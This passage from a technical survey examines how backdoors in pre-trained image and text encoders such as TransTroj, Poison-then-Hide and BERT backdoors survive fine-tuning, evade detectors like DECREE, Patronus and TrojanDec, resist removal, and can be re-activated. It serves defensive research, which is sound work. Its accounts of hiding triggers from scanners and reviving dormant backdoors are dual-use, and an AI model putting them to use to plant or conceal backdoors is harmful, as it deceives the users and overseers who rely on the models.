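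|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 15.83% | 54.10% | 45.22% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 10.50% | 11.55% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 10.32% | 10.37% | 0.04% |

When the user trained on MNIST, the backdoor had no measurable effect, but we can't tell from the last row how much of it the training removed. The middle row uses the same models as the first row, with a working backdoor, and the trigger already failed there when the test pictures were handwritten. So the trigger depends on the kind of picture it sits on. It may fail on MNIST partly because the pictures are mostly black. A black pixel can't get any darker, so the parts of the pattern that darken the picture would be lost.

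Jin and colleagues found a different limit in a second test. The attacker had put the trigger on 919 aerial photographs from other classes and labelled them "parking lot". The researchers then added some of the same photographs to the user's data, without the trigger and with their correct labels. The flip rate was 99.64% when they added none of the photographs, 6.40% when they added three quarters, and 0% when they added all 919. When they added a quarter or half of them, the results varied so much between runs that the averages, 46% and 49% respectively, mean very little.

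The user's data still contained no trigger, so it would not have affected a backdoor like the one in the first toy model. The attacker had replaced the original photographs with triggered copies in training, and the encoder may have linked the target label to those particular photographs as well as to the trigger pattern.

But this limit doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In the first row of the table above, the user's roughly 600,000 SVHN pictures included the attacker's training set, and the backdoor survived. At the usual poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker would have altered about 3,650 pictures, or 0.6% of the user's data. The 919 aerial photographs made up a much larger share, about 5% or more. Correct versions of the poisoned pictures may erase the backdoor only when they make up a large enough share of the user's data.

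The main result on house numbers probably comes from the same runs as that first row. Both have a success rate of 54.10% and an accuracy of 97.37%, and their error margins differ only by the factor expected from two common ways of calculating them. If the runs are the same, the near-tie with the older attacks also involved overlapping data and a single target digit, although Jin and colleagues describe it as a test without overlap, averaged over all ten digits.

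The paper reports only one test of parameter-efficient tuning. With LoRA on house numbers, the user updated 2.54% of the parameters, and the attack success rate was 54.98%, about the same as after full fine-tuning. This shows that the backdoor can appear without full fine-tuning, but one run with one setting doesn't establish how often it will.

### Which limits might apply to TransTroj

None of these tests used TransTroj, and its design gives reasons to expect different results. Its attacker optimises the trigger over 50,000 varied photographs instead of pictures for one task, and the sunflower backdoor worked on both the tiny images of CIFAR-100 and the ordinary photographs of the Caltech sets. But Wang and colleagues didn't try anything as different as handwriting. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of hand-drawn pictures of ImageNet classes that Liang and colleagues used to test BadCLIP, would suit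 such an experiment. Researchers would need to test the trigger on the drawings before fine-tuning as well as after, or they could again mistake a failure for forgetting.

Pictures that reappear in the user's data are less likely to limit TransTroj. Its injection training already teaches the encoder to treat the clean and triggered versions of every shadow image differently, so clean copies would add little that contradicts the backdoor.

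Wang and colleagues tested TransTroj on CLIP with a frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning, and its success rate was at least 98.85% in both cases. LoRA falls between these two cases, so it is unlikely to remove the backdoor at ordinary settings.

Jin and colleagues' comparison of triggers casts more doubt on Wang's explanation. They repeated their attack with random noise, a wave pattern and the trigger from Latent Backdoor, which imitates the target class's features, all under the same limit of 8 per pixel. These substitutes could reach high success rates after injection training, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Making a trigger resemble the target class in the clean model was therefore not enough to make the backdoor persist, even with a faint pattern. TransTroj's injection training may still explain its persistence, since it pulls the final embeddings towards the target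 class, whereas Jin's trains the model to produce a label.

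## Detecting a backdoored model or a triggered input

A user can search an encoder for a backdoor before building on it, or check each input once the finished model is running. Wang and colleagues did not test any detectors on TransTroj, and nobody else seems to have published such a test, so the evidence comes from related attacks. Most of these use triggers that are easier to find than TransTroj's.

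### Traces in the embeddings

*Patronus*, a defence for language models, compares embeddings in a clean BERT and in one whose backdoor ties triggers to fixed vectors. The table gives average cosine similarities.

| Similarity between | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same text with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

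Adding the trigger word barely changes a text's embedding in the clean model, but in the backdoored model it turns the embedding by almost a right angle and gives all texts with the trigger nearly the same embedding. A defender can therefore look for inputs whose embeddings are far from those of clean data or unusually close to one another.

TransTroj should make triggered pictures harder to detect by their distance from clean data, because it moves their embeddings into a real class. A defender who compared a triggered cat's embedding with those of many clean pictures would find it among the dogs instead of in an empty region. The trigger moves the cat far from its clean embedding (similarity 0.20 in the running example), but the defender can see this only by comparing both versions of the picture.

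Triggered inputs should still be close to one another. If two triggered pictures each have a similarity of 0.98 with the reference embedding, their similarity with each other is at least 0.92. Two pictures of real dogs that each have a similarity of 0.9 with the reference could have a similarity with each other as low as 0.62. A batch of triggered pictures would then be more uniform than a batch of real dog pictures. This is an inference from TransTroj's loss function, not a measurement.

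### How DECREE searches for a small trigger

Trigger inversion means searching a suspect model for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early version, works on finished classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

Scanning a classifier built on an encoder can miss a backdoor when the person scanning doesn't know which task the attacker had in mind. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder whose target was the digit 1. Neural Cleanse flags a classifier when its anomaly index is above 2. The index was 2.18 for the house-number classifier, but 1.23 for the everyday-object classifier and 1.49 for the traffic-sign classifier,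 neither of which has a class for the digit. A model hub scanning encoders this way would have to guess the right task for each one.

Their own method, DECREE, needs neither a classifier nor labels. It looks for a pattern that gives all pictures nearly the same embedding, wherever that embedding lies. The search adjusts a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

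$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$$

It makes the mask as small as possible while keeping the pictures' embeddings almost identical:

$$\min_{m,t}\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $N$ the number of pictures in a batch, and $\|m\|_1$ the sum of the mask's values. (The paper defines $m$ the other way round, as the share of the pixel that stays. Minimising that would reward covering the whole picture, so this is probably a slip in the notation.)

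DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A backdoored encoder already maps triggered pictures to similar embeddings, so a small pattern is enough to move any picture's embedding close to theirs. In a clean encoder, the pattern has to cover much more of the picture before the embeddings become similar.

The pattern that DECREE finds can be smaller than the attacker's trigger. When the trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the picture, the recovered mask had a relative size of 0.037. With a square covering 19.1%, it was 0.049. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger.

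DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and only 2 of 111 clean ones. Scanning one encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and the method also worked with pictures from outside the encoder's training data. However, the test favoured the detector because the main attacks used patches and, when the attack's target was an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders whose backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time on the intended task.

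### Hiding the cluster from DECREE

An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a loss term that pushes the embeddings of triggered images apart. Feng and colleagues tested this with BadEncoder, training ten encoders for each weight they gave the loss term.

| Weight of the new term | Attack success rate | Relative size of recovered mask | Below DECREE's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 0.056 | Yes |
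| 0.5 | 93.60% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.90% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.00% | 0.276 | No |

The attacker could evade the detector, but only by giving up much of the backdoor's success. This suggests that TransTroj's tight cluster would also be hard to hide, since both attacks pull triggered pictures towards a fixed target. But an attacker might avoid this trade-off by matching each triggered picture to a different real dog, so that the triggered pictures were as varied as the class itself. The experiment didn't test this, because its extra term pushed triggered pictures apart without regard to where real members of the class lie.

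### Faint patterns over the whole picture

DECREE did worse with triggers that cover the whole image. When Feng and colleagues tested it on CTRL, an attack with such a trigger, the recovered mask had a relative size of about 0.23, well above the threshold. They attributed the failure to having designed the method for patches.

They also tried to plant two other whole-image triggers with BadEncoder's training procedure. The attack success rates on STL10 were 10.23% and 10.02%, about the base rate, so they concluded that such attacks can hardly succeed against pre-trained encoders. TransTroj later showed that these attacks can succeed, at least when the attacker first optimises the trigger for the encoder.

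A rough calculation suggests that DECREE could, in principle, flag a trigger as faint as TransTroj's. When the search blends a pixel of value 128 with white, a mask value of $m$ raises it by at most $127m$, so a change of 10 needs a mask value of about 0.08. A mask with that value everywhere would have a relative size of 0.08, just under DECREE's threshold. But blending can't reproduce TransTroj's pattern exactly, because the same mask value would raise a dark pixel of 50 by 16 and a bright one of 200 by only 4. The result for CTRL also suggests that the search may produce a much larger mask.

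A detector could instead search for a faint pattern to add to the pixels, as TransTroj's own first stage does. Finding one would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean encoders also have universal adversarial perturbations. The detector would have to find the faintest pattern that still works and compare its strength with the same measurement on clean encoders of the same kind. TransTroj's injection training strengthens the response to the trigger, so a backdoored encoder should respond to a fainter pattern.

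### Tests on Poison-then-Hide

The tests closest to TransTroj are by Jin and colleagues, who ran both detectors on ResNet-50 models with a backdoor for aerial photographs. Their trigger, like TransTroj's, is a faint pattern over the whole picture.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Backdoored, before fine-tuning | Backdoored, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
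| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Even the one correct alarm may have been luck, because the five classes that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious in that model didn't include the attacker's target.

DECREE missed the backdoor before fine-tuning because Poison-then-Hide suppresses it before release. Suppression can't explain the misses after fine-tuning, when the trigger worked 87% of the time. The pattern DECREE recovered looked nothing like the real trigger, and its mask didn't single out any part of the image, which is consistent with the problem with whole-image triggers. Another possible reason is that Poison-then-Hide trains the model to produce a label and doesn't directly train it to produce identical embeddings, so the embeddings may not form a tight cluster for DECREE to find. TransTroj does train for such a cluster, so DECREE might do better against it.

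CLIP-Inspector, a newer trigger-inversion method, was much more successful. It was designed for CLIP models that users adapt by prompt tuning, and it searches for the trigger using images from outside the user's task. Jin and colleagues adapted it to their setting, where it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models.

The method can also use the reconstructed trigger to repair a model. The repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, about the base rate, compared with an average of 60.41% for fine-tuned CLIP models without the defence. Accuracy on clean pictures was almost unchanged at 95.07%.

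Trigger inversion can therefore work against a faint pattern over the whole picture, though the test included only five models from one attack. CLIP-Inspector is the obvious first method to test on TransTroj because Wang and colleagues also attacked CLIP, but it is specific to CLIP and can't be used on the three other encoders.

### Why Patronus searches for trigger words

A defender might find and record the embedding that triggered inputs share in the downloaded model, and later reject any input whose embedding comes close to it. But full fine-tuning moves the embeddings. *Patronus* calls this "parameter shift" and criticises LMSanitator, an earlier detector for language models, for relying on outputs that go out of date.

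The running example shows how this can happen while the backdoor still works. Suppose the defender records (0.98, 0.20) as the embedding of triggered cats. The user's training then rotates all embeddings by 53 degrees, including the trigger's contribution, so the triggered cat moves to (0.75, −0.66). Its similarity with the recorded embedding is only 0.60. A filter that rejects inputs with similarity above 0.9 would let the triggered cat through, and the user's model would still classify it as a dog.

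Fine-tuning doesn't change the trigger, however. Patronus therefore searches the downloaded model for the words that activate the backdoor, so that the defender can block them or train the model to ignore them.

The search starts with eight random words by default and inserts them into clean texts. It then replaces the words step by step to make texts with the same word more similar to one another and less similar to all other texts. For text $i$, with an embedding $z_i$ scaled to length 1, the loss is

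$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other texts with the same word and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose a batch contains text $i$, one other text with the same word, and the clean version of text $i$. With the similarities from the backdoored BERT, 0.99 and 0.08, the loss is about 0.15. With those from the clean BERT, 0.65 and 0.97, it is about 1.06. A real trigger therefore stands out as a word with a low loss.

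A search can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel. Patronus instead calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's input vector $e_t$, and uses it to estimate how much each possible replacement $w$ would change the loss:

$$(e_w-e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal L$$

The search tries the most promising replacements and repeats the process. Some triggers are long words that the model splits into several tokens. Because most random combinations of tokens aren't words, the search uses a dictionary of 7,000 whole words to find these triggers. After each round, it excludes the triggers it has already found and starts again.

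A candidate word then passes if the similarity between texts with and without it is below 0.4 and the similarity among different texts containing it is above 0.9. These thresholds correctly classified 98.7% of a mixture of ordinary words and real triggers.

### What Patronus found

*Patronus* reports that, in experiments with NeuBA and the attack by Shen and colleagues, the method found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones. The clean sample is small, and a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of clean models would still raise no alarm on 15 of them about one time in twenty.

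Finding every trigger was harder. In a separate test with six triggers per model, the method found at least 98.85% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, depending on the attack. A modified version of LMSanitator found 61% to 76% of the whole-word triggers.

The attacker had planted only about half of the words that the search flagged in backdoored models. The others also behaved like triggers, apparently as a side effect of planting several triggers at once. They don't weaken the conclusion that the model has a backdoor, but a filter that blocks them all would also reject some harmless texts.

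One way for the defender to remove the backdoor is to insert the recovered words into the user's own training texts and keep the correct labels. In the first toy model, $s$ is then sometimes 1, so training can change the backdoor.

The other way is to retrain the encoder before the user's fine-tuning, so that a text with a trigger gets the same embedding as the same text without it. A frozen copy of the encoder supplies the embeddings that clean texts should keep. This essentially reverses the injection training. The table gives attack success rates for one version of Shen's attack on BERT, after fine-tuning on three tasks.

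| Task | Model without backdoor | No defence | Triggers in the user's training data | Encoder retrained first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.02% | 99.55% | 10.16% | 8.96% |
| Offensive language | 30.90% | 100% | 31.11% | 45.56% |
| News topics | 5.62% | 91.39% | 1.42% | 3.46% |

Both methods changed accuracy by less than one point on these tasks. Putting the triggers in the training data worked better for offensive language, but a plot of the embeddings suggests that it leaves part of the backdoor in place. On film reviews, texts with triggers still formed separate clusters, so the model had apparently learned to label them correctly while its embeddings still encoded the trigger. After the encoder was retrained, the texts with triggers mixed with the clean ones.

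### Why these results may not carry over to TransTroj

Patronus searches a list of words, so it can't find TransTroj's pixel pattern. The argument about parameter shift still applies to images, since the user's fine-tuning doesn't alter the trigger there either. But a version for images would need a different search method, and it would have the same difficulty with faint patterns as DECREE.

Even for text, an attack like TransTroj might pass the checks. Two clean texts in the backdoored BERT have an average similarity of 0.69. If a trigger moved a text to where another class of real texts lies, the similarity between the triggered text and its clean version might be around 0.6 or 0.7. This is well above the limit of 0.4, so the check would classify the trigger word as harmless. The attack would be easier to detect in image encoders, because unrelated pictures had an average similarity of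 only 0.22 in the clean encoder that Feng and colleagues measured.

*Patronus* tests three attackers who try to evade it, but none of them moves triggered texts into a real class. The first kept triggered texts close to their own clean versions, which directly opposes the backdoor, and the second spread triggered texts apart. Both mostly ruined their own attack. The third made different triggers produce similar embeddings, and with Shen's attack this backdoor still worked. However, Patronus could still find its triggers, and purification reduced the attack's success rate on news topics from 100% to below 5%.

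### Checking one input at a time

Someone who uses an encoder through an online service can't inspect its weights but can check the inputs. *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) covers part of an image with a square of random pixels, compares the embedding with that of the uncovered image, and repeats this with the square in different places. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the square is 15 pixels wide and moves one pixel at a time, which gives up to 324 positions.

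TrojanDec masks a square of the picture in different positions and compares the embedding of each masked version with that of the original. Masking part of a clean picture usually changes its embedding only a little. If the picture contains a trigger, the similarity depends on whether the square covers the trigger. In one example, most similarities were below 0.7 when the square hid at least a quarter of the trigger, and above 0.9 otherwise. TrojanDec tests whether the similarities form one group or two, and flags the picture if there are two. It then takes the masked picture with the lowest similarity, which probably has the trigger covered, and fills in the gap with an image-generating model.

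Liu and colleagues tested this mainly on BadEncoder. With encoders trained on CIFAR-10 or STL10, it missed at most 1.12% of triggered images and wrongly flagged at most 1.11% of clean ones. On STL10 images, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.43%, while accuracy fell from 73.75% to 73.15%. With a backdoored CLIP encoder, it cut the attack success rate on traffic signs from 97.02% to 3.82%.

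The method assumes that the trigger is a patch, and Liu and colleagues leave other kinds to future work. TransTroj's pattern fills the whole picture, so a square 15 pixels wide would hide 22% of it in any position. Because every position would hide only part of the trigger, the similarities might well form a single group. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made the square too large. Almost every position then covered much of the patch, and the method missed more triggered pictures.

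One of the triggers tested blends into the whole picture, but its backdoor was weak on two of three datasets and reduced accuracy. The test therefore gives little evidence about faint triggers that work well.

DeDe, another check on individual inputs, trains a decoder to reconstruct pictures from their embeddings. If an encoder gives a picture of a cat with the trigger the embedding of a dog, the reconstruction should look unlike the cat, which would reveal the attack. In principle, DeDe should detect TransTroj, because it doesn't require the triggered picture to lie far from clean data.

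DeDe failed when Jin and colleagues tried it on Poison-then-Hide. It rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures and distinguished triggered pictures from clean ones at close to chance. It lowered the attack success rate, but mainly by rejecting most inputs, which makes it impractical to deploy. The result may differ for TransTroj, whose triggered embeddings should contain much less information about the original picture.

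### What cryptography implies about undetectable backdoors

A better detector might succeed where these failed. For some backdoors, however, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect every practical detector to fail. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

One backdoor construction adds a digital signature check to a classifier. The attacker, who has the secret key, can make a small change to an input so that it carries a valid signature, which makes the model change its answer. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't find an input that exposes the backdoor without forging a signature. Someone who examines the weights could still find the part of the network that performs the check.

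Another construction is undetectable even to a defender who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to specific learning methods in which part of the network consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from an altered distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the original.

No practical scanner can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. TransTroj may still be detectable, because it has not been proven undetectable and its training pulls triggered pictures into a tight cluster that a suitable search might find. The theorems also assume that the defender has no trusted original to compare with. If an outsider republishes an altered copy of a public encoder, anyone can compare it with the original and see that the weights differ, although this alone doesn't show why.

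Nor does an undetectable backdoor have to be a permanent one, since further training can erase a backdoor that nobody has found.

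## Removing the backdoor

A user who suspects an encoder can treat it without first finding the backdoor, by wiping some of its weights, switching off some of its neurons or retraining it in an unusual way. Judging whether this worked requires three measurements, though few tests report them all: the ASR straight after the treatment, the ASR after further clean fine-tuning, and clean accuracy. The second ASR is needed because the user will probably keep training the model, and the backdoor may come back. Clean accuracy is needed because a treatment can remove the backdoor by ruining the model, as replacing every weight with a random number would.

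### Resetting layers in TransTroj

Wang and colleagues tested two removal methods on TransTroj, using ResNet-18, the pet dataset and "Samoyed" as the target class. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

Re-initialisation replaces the weights of the last few layers with random numbers before the user fine-tunes the model. If the link between the trigger and the target class sits in those layers, the reset destroys it, and fine-tuning on clean pictures can't restore it. Wang and colleagues reset up to eight of ResNet-18's 17 convolutional layers. The ASR stayed high until they reset the last four, when it fell from 99.73% to 32.92%. Accuracy fell from 88.33% to 79.49%.

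This is a large intervention, because the last four layers of a ResNet-18 are among its widest and contain about 74% of the encoder's weights. The model still classified a third of the triggered pictures as Samoyeds, compared with a base rate of about 3% for one of 37 breeds.

The likely reason is that the attack works through the whole encoder. The attacker optimises the trigger through every layer of the clean model, and injection training then adjusts all of them. The first 13 layers therefore probably give a triggered picture some of the features of a Samoyed before it reaches the reset layers. New layers that learn to recognise Samoyeds from these features will also respond to the trigger. TransTroj's loss only compares final embeddings, so it doesn't force the earlier layers to align. The remaining 32.92% suggests that they partly do, although the same trigger might also have had some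 effect on a clean encoder with its last four layers reset.

The reset comes before the user's fine-tuning, so this ASR was measured after one round of clean training. Wang and colleagues don't report a second round. They conclude that re-initialisation can't provide both safety and accuracy, but they tested it on the smallest of their six datasets, with only 3,680 pictures to train more than eight million new weights. A user with more data might lose less accuracy.

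### Pruning neurons in TransTroj

Fine-pruning targets backdoors that use neurons that are dormant on clean pictures. The defender measures how strongly each channel (the output of one filter in a convolutional network) responds to clean pictures, switches off the least active ones, and fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. With half the channels switched off, TransTroj's ASR fell only to 89.59%, while accuracy fell slightly more, to 76.73%.

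A triggered picture must have the embedding of a real Samoyed, so it depends on channels that real Samoyeds also activate. Pruning does not remove these channels. In the running example, suppose the second entry of the embedding is less active and the defender sets it to zero. The triggered cat moves from (0.98, 0.20) to (0.98, 0) and remains a "dog". The ordinary cat moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0), so the model can no longer recognise it.

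Wang and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning the model after pruning, which is the other half of the original method. Fine-tuning would probably have restored much of the accuracy. Its effect on the backdoor is less clear, and results from Poison-then-Hide suggest that the ASR could have risen.

### Backdoors that return after treatment

Jin and colleagues tested pruning and two other treatments on Poison-then-Hide, using a ResNet-50 and aerial photographs in 45 classes. For pruning, they switched off the least active 20% of channels in each of the later convolutional layers. They measured the attack success rate before and after further clean training.

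MIMIC is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. In Jin's version, the suspect encoder learns to imitate a reference encoder by minimising

$$\mathcal L=1-\cos(z_s,z_t)+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}+\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\,\big\|A^{(s)}_\ell-A^{(t)}_\ell\big\|^2$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the suspect and reference encoders' embeddings of the same picture. The second term makes two noisy copies of a picture have similar embeddings. The last term compares maps $A_\ell$ of where in the picture each layer responds most strongly, with a larger weight $w_\ell$ for layers whose output carries more information about the final embedding. The reference was either a clean encoder or a pruned one. The pruned one is presumably meant for defenders who have no clean encoder.

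MARTINI tries to reconstruct triggered pictures and then trains the model to give them their correct labels.

| Treatment | ASR straight after | Accuracy straight after | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Accuracy after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (encoder as released) | 0.01% | 2.09% | 87.05% | 92.87% |
| Pruning the released encoder | 0.16% | 3.15% | 60.46% | 92.22% |
| Pruning the fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 61.69% | 47.63% | 92.38% |
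| MIMIC on the released encoder, clean reference | 0.33% | not reported | 19.93% | not reported |
| MIMIC on the released encoder, pruned reference | 3.80% | not reported | 47.49% | not reported |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.33% | not reported | 6.70% | not reported |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.89% | not reported | 25.06% | not reported |
| MARTINI | 99.85% | 61.97% | 81.50% | 91.83% |

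A low ASR straight after treating the released encoder doesn't show that the treatment worked, because Poison-then-Hide keeps the backdoor dormant at that stage with or without treatment. Results from the fine-tuned model are more informative. Pruning it seemed to remove most of the backdoor but also removed a third of the accuracy, and both came back together when Jin and colleagues trained the model again. A fixed gate keeps the pruned channels switched off, so the backdoor presumably returned through channels that it shares with the clean task.

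MIMIC's low rates overstate its usefulness. An ASR of 0.33% is well below the base rate of about 2%, which suggests that the treated models were not classifying normally. After further training, the best variant had an ASR of 6.70% ± 5.48 points, so the treatment may have removed the backdoor completely in some runs. But that variant requires a clean encoder, and a defender who has one could use it instead of the treated one.

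MARTINI did not remove the backdoor. The ASR fell only during the fine-tuning that followed, and ended close to the untreated model's 87.05%. This comparison is a little uncertain. Jin and colleagues' appendix describes the model treated with MARTINI as already fine-tuned, but the accuracy and ASR they list for it before treatment are identical to those of the poisoned encoder before they hid its backdoor.

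Removal methods that recover the trigger have done better. CLIP-Inspector's repair lowered the ASR to the base rate without hurting accuracy, though Jin and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the repaired models further. Patronus purified language models, and their ASR stayed low even after the user fine-tuned them.

### Why a low success rate can mean dormancy

In the second toy model, the backdoor stopped working once the trigger added only 0.6 to the target score, too little to close the gap of 1, but the connection between the trigger and the hidden unit remained. More training or a change to the trigger could therefore bring the backdoor back. If an altered trigger activated the hidden unit twice as strongly, it would add 1.2, enough to close the gap without any change to the model.

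Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for such remains in treated classifiers. They first identified the neurons in the backdoored model whose output changes most when the trigger is added. They then measured how similarly these neurons respond to triggered pictures in the treated model $D$, the backdoored model $A$ and a clean model $C$. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

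$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

where $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity between two models' responses at layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If a treated model's similarity with the backdoored model is 0.8 at some layer, and the clean model's is 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. Many treated models had high coefficients even though their ASR was close to zero.

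Zhu and colleagues then searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make the backdoor work again. In the main test, they could alter each pixel by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255. After feature shift tuning, the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 was 2.40% with the original triggers and 96.49% with the altered ones.

Some of this would have happened in any model, because clean classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models, a control the TransTroj experiments lack. The table shows success rates with the altered triggers, averaged over the attacks. For the treated models, the rates are also averaged over the treatments.

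| Model and dataset | Clean model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the apparent reactivation is ordinary vulnerability. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is much better evidence that part of the backdoor remained. Zhu and colleagues also found that, in most cases, models with higher coefficients were easier to attack with an altered trigger.

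Testing with an altered trigger leaves the model unchanged, unlike further clean training. But both tests can exploit the same leftover weights, so a treatment that fails one is likely to fail the other. This study did not test TransTroj, BadEncoder or BadCLIP.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model near the weights it started with. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning pushes it further by looking for weights that have a low error even after a small disturbance. Each step first moves the weights $w$ a distance $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights:

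$$\epsilon=\gamma\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(w)}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(w)\|},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the second toy model, the error is half the squared distance between $u$ and its best value, 0.2. When $u$ has fallen to 0.25, the ordinary gradient is 0.05. Sharpness-aware training with $\gamma=0.1$ calculates the gradient at 0.35 instead, where it is 0.15, so the step is three times as large. A model trained this way is less likely to settle in the first narrow minimum it reaches.

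However, the method can't weaken the backdoor in the first toy model. The gradient on $v$ is zero on clean pictures, so the disturbance doesn't change $v$, and the gradient is still zero afterward.

In Zhu's tests, the defender had 5% of CIFAR-10's training images, all clean. FT-SAM, a sharpness-aware method, reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks from 98.26% to 4.35%. For the Blended backdoor, the ASR after treatment was 12.17% and accuracy on clean images was 92.88%. Altering the triggers raised the average ASR to 95.97%. Attackers needed the treated model's weights to achieve this, but those who could only submit images and read the scores still reached 75.10%.

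Zhu and colleagues also report an ASR of 84.77% when attackers prepare the altered trigger on their own treated models. That figure is doubtful because all seven results behind it are identical to those for a different defence in another test. The rate was 80.55% for SAU, another strong defence in the same comparison.

None of the seven attacks was designed to match the embeddings of a target class. FT-SAM should be able to change the weights that TransTroj's backdoor uses, since many of them also help process real pictures of the target class. But changing them doesn't necessarily separate triggered pictures from the target class, and injection training gives the backdoor a margin against small shifts. BadCLIP++ addresses this kind of defense directly by searching for a wide region of low backdoor error.

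### CleanCLIP

CLIP learns by pulling the embedding of each picture towards that of its caption and pushing it away from other captions. CleanCLIP continues this training on clean pairs and adds two tasks that don't compare pictures with captions. The model has to match each picture with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{picture–caption}}+\lambda\,(\mathcal L_{\text{picture–picture}}+\mathcal L_{\text{caption–caption}})$$

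The additional tasks make the model learn about images and text separately, which is supposed to weaken accidental links between a visual detail and a caption.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on four backdoors, with CLIP classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with sentences.

| Average over four attacks | Original trigger | Altered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 92.57% | – |
| Continued clean training | 56.84% | 92.08% |
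| CleanCLIP | 26.84% | 80.46% |

CleanCLIP worked better than continuing CLIP's normal training, but it didn't make these backdoors dormant, let alone remove them. After CleanCLIP, the attack success rate with the original trigger ranged from 17.29% for a BadNets patch to 49.82% for TrojanVQA, compared with a base rate of around 0.1% for 1,000 classes.

CleanCLIP has even more difficulty with attacks that align embeddings, such as BadCLIP. No one seems to have tested it on TransTroj. CleanCLIP weakens accidental links between pictures and captions, which would not obviously affect TransTroj, because that attack moves triggered pictures towards photographs of the target class and never trains on captions. CleanCLIP also needs pairs of pictures and texts, so a user couldn't apply it to the three other encoders that Wang and colleagues attacked.

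### Resetting only the channels a task doesn't need

Re-initialising whole layers discards useful features along with the backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective method, T-Core, which looks for parts of the encoder that are clearly useful for the user's task and resets the rest. It is meant for users who don't trust their own training data either and who lack the resources to train the whole network.

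T-Core first selects pictures that are very likely to be clean. It selects 1% of each class, choosing pictures that belong to the largest cluster at every layer it examines and whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 tests with poisoned datasets, none of the selected pictures was poisoned.

T-Core finds more clean pictures by training the classifier on the remaining data and on wrong labels for the pictures already in its trusted set. This makes the classifier worse at recognizing clean pictures in general, so other clean pictures tend to have the largest errors. The method adds those to the trusted set until the set contains 10% of the data. A user whose data is known to be clean, as in TransTroj's setting, would not need this search.

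The next step is the one that deals with a backdoored encoder. T-Core deliberately makes the model worse at the user's task by changing only its normalisation layers, which rescale the channels:

$$\max_{\theta_{\text{norm}}}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\mathcal L(f(g(x;\theta)),y)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$, $f$ is the classification head, and $D$ is the user's dataset. It then freezes these damaged weights, $\hat\theta$, and restores the accuracy by adjusting a mask $m$ with one value between 0 and 1 for each channel, using only trusted pictures:

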